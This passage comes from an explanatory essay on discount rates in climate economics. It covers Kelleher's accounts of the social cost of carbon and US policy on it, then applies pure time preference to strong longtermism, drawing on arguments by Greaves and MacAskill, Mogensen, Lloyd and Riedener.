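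Their paper also discusses a proposed replacement for the standard utility function. In the standard function, η determines both how strongly people dislike risk and how much less a dollar is worth to someone richer. The function developed by the economists Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin separates the two, which makes it easier to match behavior in financial markets. But it treats society as a single person with a very long life. Kelleher and Wagner see this as a serious defect, because climate policy imposes losses on some people for the benefit of others, and a model with only one person cannot represent that.

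### Growth after climate damage

Even economists who agree on ρ and η can get g wrong. In 2017 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine advised the government to calculate discount rates with the Ramsey formula, using projected growth in output per person. Kelleher and Wagner (2018), in *Ramsey discounting calls for subtracting climate damages from economic growth rates*, pointed out that the formula requires growth in consumption. Climate change makes consumption grow more slowly than output, because some of what the economy produces never becomes consumption. Leaving out the damage overstates how rich later people will be, and so understates the importance of harm to them.

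Kelleher and Wagner used the Academies' illustrative values (ρ = 1.1%, η = 0.88) and assumed that each degree of warming reduces output by 1.2%. Warming of 3°C by 2100 would then reduce output by 3.6%, and 5°C would reduce it by 6%.

| Growth in output per person | δ ignoring damage | δ with 3°C of warming | δ with 5°C of warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 1.98% | 1.94% | 1.92% |
| 2.2% | 3.04% | 3.00% | 2.97% |
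| 3.3% | 4.00% | 3.96% | 3.94% |

These changes raise the social cost of carbon by about 2% in the cooler case and 3.5% in the hotter one, counting damage up to 2100. The increase grows with η and can reach 13% when ρ is 0.1% and η is 4.

Larger damage also makes a larger difference. Suppose climate change reduces consumption by 10% in year 100. If η is 2, an extra dollar in that year is worth about 23% more than it would be without the damage (1/0.9² ≈ 1.23). The yearly discount rate falls by only about 0.2 percentage points, so the effect is easy to overlook. Nordhaus's model already subtracts climate damage before calculating growth, so this criticism does not apply to him.

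### Four social costs of carbon

Kelleher argues in his 2025 book that economists use the term "social cost of carbon" for four concepts, each suited to a different task. He sorts them into two families, one belonging to social choice theory, which ranks outcomes, and the other to general equilibrium theory, which studies what markets produce. The same mathematics can appear in both, so two economists can calculate the same figure and mean different things by it.

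Suppose an economist who is ranking paths and one who is looking for an efficient market outcome both arrive at $50. The first means that one more ton of carbon dioxide lowers V as much as losing $50 of consumption today. The second means that later people would together pay $50, in today's money, to prevent the ton. The first figure depends on how much we think a loss to each person matters, while the second depends on how much people can afford to pay.

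Kelleher also explained in his earlier chapter that the cost of an extra ton is the right level for a carbon tax only if the economist calculates it along the highest-ranked path. A figure calculated along the path we are actually on can still show whether cutting one more ton would be an improvement.

Kelleher (2023) used the fourfold distinction in *Social Costs of Carbon and the Veil of Ignorance*, a talk addressed to the Climate Impact Lab, a research group that estimates the social cost of carbon. The group had based its method on the veil of ignorance, the idea of choosing as if we did not know which person we would be. Kelleher urged the group to adopt a different foundation, which he said would still give it everything it wanted.

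US agencies began to use the social cost of carbon widely after a federal appeals court ruled in 2008 that they could no longer leave carbon emissions unpriced. Kelleher describes how the Interagency Working Group calculated it by running three climate-economy models on five possible futures, 10,000 times each, and discounting the resulting 150,000 streams of damage at 2.5%, 3% and 5%. The group's 2015 update put the cost of a ton emitted that year at between $11 and $105, with a central value of $36. The group defended the 5% rate partly by pointing to the interest people pay on credit cards.

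President Trump disbanded the group in 2017 and sent agencies back to older guidance, which used rates of 3% and 7%. At 7%, preventing $1,000 of damage 100 years from now is worth about $1.15 today. President Biden revived the group in 2021. Trump's executive order of January 20, 2025, "Unleashing American Energy", disbanded it again and told the Environmental Protection Agency to consider removing the social cost of carbon from federal permitting and regulatory decisions. On social media, Kelleher later quoted a statement that "it is no longer Federal government policy to maintain a uniform estimate" of what greenhouse gas emissions cost.

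In its *Critical Review* of climate research, the US Department of Energy (2025) presented results from models like Nordhaus's as the mainstream economic position on climate policy and said that his work has generally supported modest measures. If Kelleher's latest reading of Nordhaus is correct, those results depend on giving the present generation the right to pollute, an assumption the models cannot justify.

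## What the arguments imply for longtermism

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future, which can mean thousands or even millions of years, is a key moral priority. On strong versions, this is the most important consideration in many of today's decisions. Kelleher does not appear to have written about longtermism by name, so the implications below are not claims he has made. His work bears on the subject because a positive ρ, compounded over thousands of years, discounts away most of the far future's value.

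### What ρ does over thousands of years

At a ρ of 1%, well-being 1,000 years from now counts about 1/21,000 as much as today's, and at 0.1% it counts 1/2.7 as much. If the number of people and their well-being stayed constant forever, the total value of the future would be finite, like that of the endless returns on Arrow's investment. It would equal the value of about 100 present years at 1% and 1,000 at 0.1%. At 1%, everything after the first century contributes only 37 of those 100 years.

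Figures in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, by the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021), show how this can affect a decision. They put the cost of saving a life with malaria bednets at about $4,000, so $10 billion would save 2.5 million people if the cost stayed the same. They also imagine spending $10 billion to lower the risk of human extinction by one in 100,000. In the smallest future they describe, humanity lasts another million years with 10 billion lives per century, or 100 trillion lives in all, so lowering the risk by that much would save an expected one billion lives.

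| ρ | Value of that future, in present years | Value of the $10 billion spent on extinction risk, in lives saved today |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000,000 | 1 billion |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 1% | 100 | 100,000 |

If ρ is zero, lowering the risk of extinction does 400 times as much good as the bednets, but the bednets do more good if ρ is above about 0.04%. The comparison treats creating a life as equal in value to saving one, which many people would reject.

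A larger future population can change the result again. In another of Greaves and MacAskill's scenarios, conscious computer programs raise the number of lives to 100 trillion per century. At a ρ of 1%, spending on extinction risk would then beat the bednets, but only if that population arrived within about 600 years. Growth that comes much later hardly matters. A civilization that filled the galaxy might have a million billion times as many people as we do, yet at 1% it would count for less than today's population if it arrived more than about 3,500 years from now. Filling the galaxy would take much longer than that, since even light takes tens of thousands of years to cross it.

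Very low rates have the same effect over longer periods. Riedener calculates in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation* that at a rate of about 0.01%, our interests are more than 10⁴³ times as important as those of people a million years from now.

Longtermists also have to allow for extinction, but they cannot simply adopt Stern's 0.1% annual risk. At that rate, humanity could expect to last only about another 1,000 years. Greaves and MacAskill cite an estimate of at least 87,000 years if the only risks were natural. Human-made risks may be much greater, but longtermists want to reduce them, and a fixed rate cannot reflect any reduction.

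### What is best and what we ought to do

Greaves and MacAskill divide strong longtermism into two claims about the most important decisions people face today, such as how a society spends its money or which career someone chooses. They use "the far future" to mean everything after a date perhaps 100 years away.

- The axiological claim is about value. Every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and it does much more good there than in the near future.
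- The deontic claim is about duty. We ought to choose an option that is close to the best for the far future and does much more good there than in the near future.

The first claim roughly follows if we can do far more good in the far future than in the near future. Suppose the most good we can do in the near future is one unit, and some option does ten units in the far future without any net harm before then. An option that achieves at least 90% of the most good available must do at least nine units. At most one of these can come in the near future, so at least eight must come in the far future.

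Kelleher's concession that ρ is zero in a goodness ordering does not undermine this argument, but it does not show that the argument succeeds either. The simple value function Kelleher uses holds population constant, while much of the value in the table comes from people who will exist only if humanity survives. Someone can give every future person's well-being full weight and still deny that adding happy people makes the world better. Greaves and MacAskill think the argument's weakest points are the estimates of what particular projects achieve, our ignorance of long-run effects, and the reliance on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits.

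Kelleher leaves room for agent-relative reasons, which bear on the deontic claim. If we are sometimes permitted to do less than would be best, the deontic claim could be false even if the axiological claim is true.

### When the stakes are high

Greaves and MacAskill accept that we need not always do what is best, but they argue that we ought to choose a near-best option when a great deal is at stake, no serious moral prohibition forbids it, and any prerogative to do otherwise is comparatively minor. In wartime, for example, people plausibly lose their usual freedom to buy luxuries. The principle allows absolute exceptions, such as a permission to save one's own child however bad the consequences for others.

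The people in Kelleher's volcano case would have to give up almost a third of their consumption. Longtermists could ask for much less and still achieve a lot. Greaves and MacAskill reply that even if there is a limit to the sacrifice morality can require, rich societies are far below it. This seems right, so Arrow's argument rules out only extreme demands.

A prerogative to favor ourselves is irrelevant to many of the choices longtermists care about. A donor who has decided to give away $4,000 will be $4,000 poorer whether the money buys bednets or helps to prevent a pandemic centuries from now. To justify buying the bednets even if the other option would do more good, the donor needs a reason to favor living strangers over future ones, and Arrow's argument doesn't provide one.

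In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen replies to an earlier version of Greaves and MacAskill's argument and rejects the principle that prerogatives and prohibitions tend to become insignificant when the stakes are high. Mogensen also appeals to the non-identity problem. Major policies change which people meet and when they have children, and therefore who is born. People in a worse future may owe their existence to the choices we made that led to it, so it is hard to say that we made them worse off. This might weaken our duty to bring about the better future.

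Greaves and MacAskill answer that the same reasoning would remove much of our duty to fight climate change, since most of its victims are not yet born and climate policy will affect who they are. This is a good reply when the worse future contains people who suffer, but it is less convincing for extinction, which leaves no later people to suffer. Much of the case for strong longtermism depends on preventing extinction.

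A prerogative is also only a permission, so someone who gives up more than morality requires does nothing wrong and may have excellent reasons for it. The Effective Altruism Forum post *In defense of stakes sensitivity* argues similarly that our reasons to choose the best option can be decisive even if we have no duty to choose it.

### Extra weight that levels off

If we may favor our own generation even when the stakes are high, whether that defeats longtermism depends on the form the extra weight takes. In the bednet example, a compounding discount rate of 0.04% a year is enough to make bednets the better choice. A fixed multiplier on the well-being of everyone now alive would have to exceed 400, or 4 million in the future with conscious computer programs, and a large enough future would outweigh any fixed multiplier.

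A prerogative to favor ourselves seems to support discounting all later generations by the same factor rather than at a compounding rate, since it gives us no reason to favor one later generation over another.

Mogensen draws on Kelleher's observation that economists' value functions need not be impartial to defend a view called discounting for kinship. On this view, we may favor our children over our grandchildren, and our grandchildren over later descendants, because family ties weaken with distance. But this extra weight is added to the concern we owe to everyone, so even our most distant descendants cannot count for less than strangers alive today.

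This limits the discount. At 1.5% a year, well-being 500 years from now counts 1/1,710 as much as ours. Anyone who accepts that weight must also be willing to put a benefit to one family member ahead of equal benefits to 1,710 living strangers, which Mogensen thinks would take excessive "clan loyalty". Mogensen suggests that, extinction risk aside, the weight should never fall below about 1/500, and concludes that concern for a large enough future population could still dominate our decisions.

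Kinship also gives a donor no reason to favor either bednets or the far future if neither group of beneficiaries includes the donor's relatives. Mogensen responds by treating everyone now alive as a group. For example, suppose two parents who are strangers to each other can save two of three drowning people, but only by working together. Two of the three are their children, one from each family, and the third is a stranger to both parents. Together they should save their children, although neither parent alone has a reason to prefer the other's child to the stranger. Humanity as a whole might likewise have reason to favor the next generation, which consists of everybody's children.

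Mogensen thinks the limit on the discount remains even though there are no living strangers from that point of view. If we discovered human beings on another planet, we would owe them some concern, and whether such people exist should not affect how much our descendants count.

Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, also argues for a weight that falls and then levels off. A constant rate has the same problem as in the Cleopatra example, because saving one person today would take priority over saving a billion people far enough in the future. Lloyd holds instead that we have a general duty to save people that does not weaken with time.

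Lloyd then calculates how low the weight on distant lives would have to be to change a donor's choice. On the most favorable estimate Lloyd considers, preventing biological disasters adds one expected future life for about $7. A donor with $3,500 could add 500 expected future lives this way or save one person from malaria now. Saving the person from malaria is better if a distant life counts for less than about 1/500 as much as a present one, which Lloyd considers reasonably plausible.

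Mogensen's lower limit and Lloyd's threshold happen to be the same fraction, so on these figures the two approaches can lead to opposite choices. But the threshold depends on how large we assume the future will be. If the same $7 added 10,000 expected lives instead of one, spending on malaria would be the better choice only if distant lives counted for less than one 5-millionth as much as present ones, and it is much harder to believe that we owe future people so little.

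### Reasons to favor living strangers

Lloyd thinks closeness in time strengthens some duties in its own right. In one example, someone in a bunker can disarm only one of two missiles. One will kill 5,000 people in five days, and the other will kill 6,000 people in 70 years. Many people Lloyd has spoken to would disarm the first. Lloyd defends the view that we are sometimes required to prioritize people nearer in time. According to Lloyd, Kelleher expresses some attraction in a 2017 paper to the weaker view that we are sometimes permitted to do so, but does not defend it.

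A 2003 survey by Shane Frederick gives this some support. Asked how many lives a program would have to save in 100 years to match one that saves 100 lives this year, the median respondent said 324, which corresponds to a ρ of about 1.2%. Yet 64% of respondents also said that a death next year and a death in 100 years were equally bad. Lloyd points out that people can hold both views if the first is about what to do and the second is about how bad an outcome is, which is Kelleher's distinction between the two kinds of ordering. This is only one survey, though, and Frederick warned that the question itself may have led respondents to think future lives should count for less.

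Lloyd's explanation of why time matters is weaker than the missile example. At any moment, we can still influence only a limited set of future events. People who live close together in time share more of those events, and Lloyd suggests that this shared responsibility creates a bond, somewhat as friendship does. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, also appeal to overlapping moral concern, along with equality and special duties. But Lloyd acknowledges that the bond holds only between people who can have moral duties. Most people who die of malaria are young children, who do not yet have any, so it is unclear that the bond gives us an extra reason to save them.

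Riedener's argument does not depend on such a bond. Riedener, who does not cite Kelleher, agrees that kinship justifies too small a discount, and looks for other reasons to care less about far-future people than about strangers alive today. One is authenticity. People a million years from now may value things we cannot imagine, such as an art form for people who can sense magnetic fields. If we promote goods we cannot appreciate, we are like someone who teaches Zen without enjoying or understanding it.

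The other reason concerns meaning in life. A sperm donor and the mother who raises the child both helped bring about the child's good life, but this adds more meaning to the mother's life because the child's good life reflects her care and values. Our influence on people in a million years would be even more remote than the donor's.

Riedener recognizes that a flat factor would not be enough, because the number of future people could outweigh it. He therefore argues that concern for people now alive should sometimes take priority however many future people are at stake. He still thinks we should do much more for the far future than we do now. Karri Heikkinen argues that strong longtermism conflicts with moral views that limit how far small benefits to many people can add up, and advises longtermists to argue against those views instead of accommodating them. Greaves and MacAskill do argue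 against them. They note that a British citizen who fought in the Second World War would have made almost no difference to any one person's prospects, but may still have had a duty to fight.

Riedener's two reasons seem strongest against devoting a whole life to the far future and are weaker against particular projects, especially those that prevent suffering. We don't need to understand magnetic art to know that agony is bad, and Riedener accepts that we could care authentically about future pleasure if pleasure were all that made a life good.

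### Harms and public money

All these permissions look weaker when we would cause the harm ourselves. If people enrich themselves by doing research that could release a deadly virus, the fact that most of the victims would live far in the future would be a poor excuse.

Mogensen and Lloyd both think relationships matter to the ethics of harming as well as helping. It is worse to divert a runaway trolley toward your own child than toward a stranger, even to save five people. Lloyd adds that some people think the duty not to kill fades faster with time than the duty to save. But the trolley case shows only that we have an extra reason not to harm our own children, not that we may harm strangers for our own benefit, which a discount on the damage from our emissions would allow.

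Cline's point that harming is worse than failing to help supports strong longtermism less than it may seem to. A generation that causes extinction wrongs the people it kills, but it doesn't harm the trillions who would have lived later, because they never exist. The duty not to harm therefore gives us a stronger reason to avoid leaving later people a damaged planet than to maximize their number.

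Kelleher writes mainly about public policy, where prerogatives may carry less weight than they do in private life. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, argue that the standard case for longtermism may be more robust for institutions than for individuals. Riedener's reasons concern making one's own life authentic or meaningful, so they fit taxpayers better than governments. Taxpayers could reasonably object to giving up a third of their income. But $10 billion comes to about $30 for each person in the United States, and it is hard to see how a prerogative could cover a sacrifice that small.
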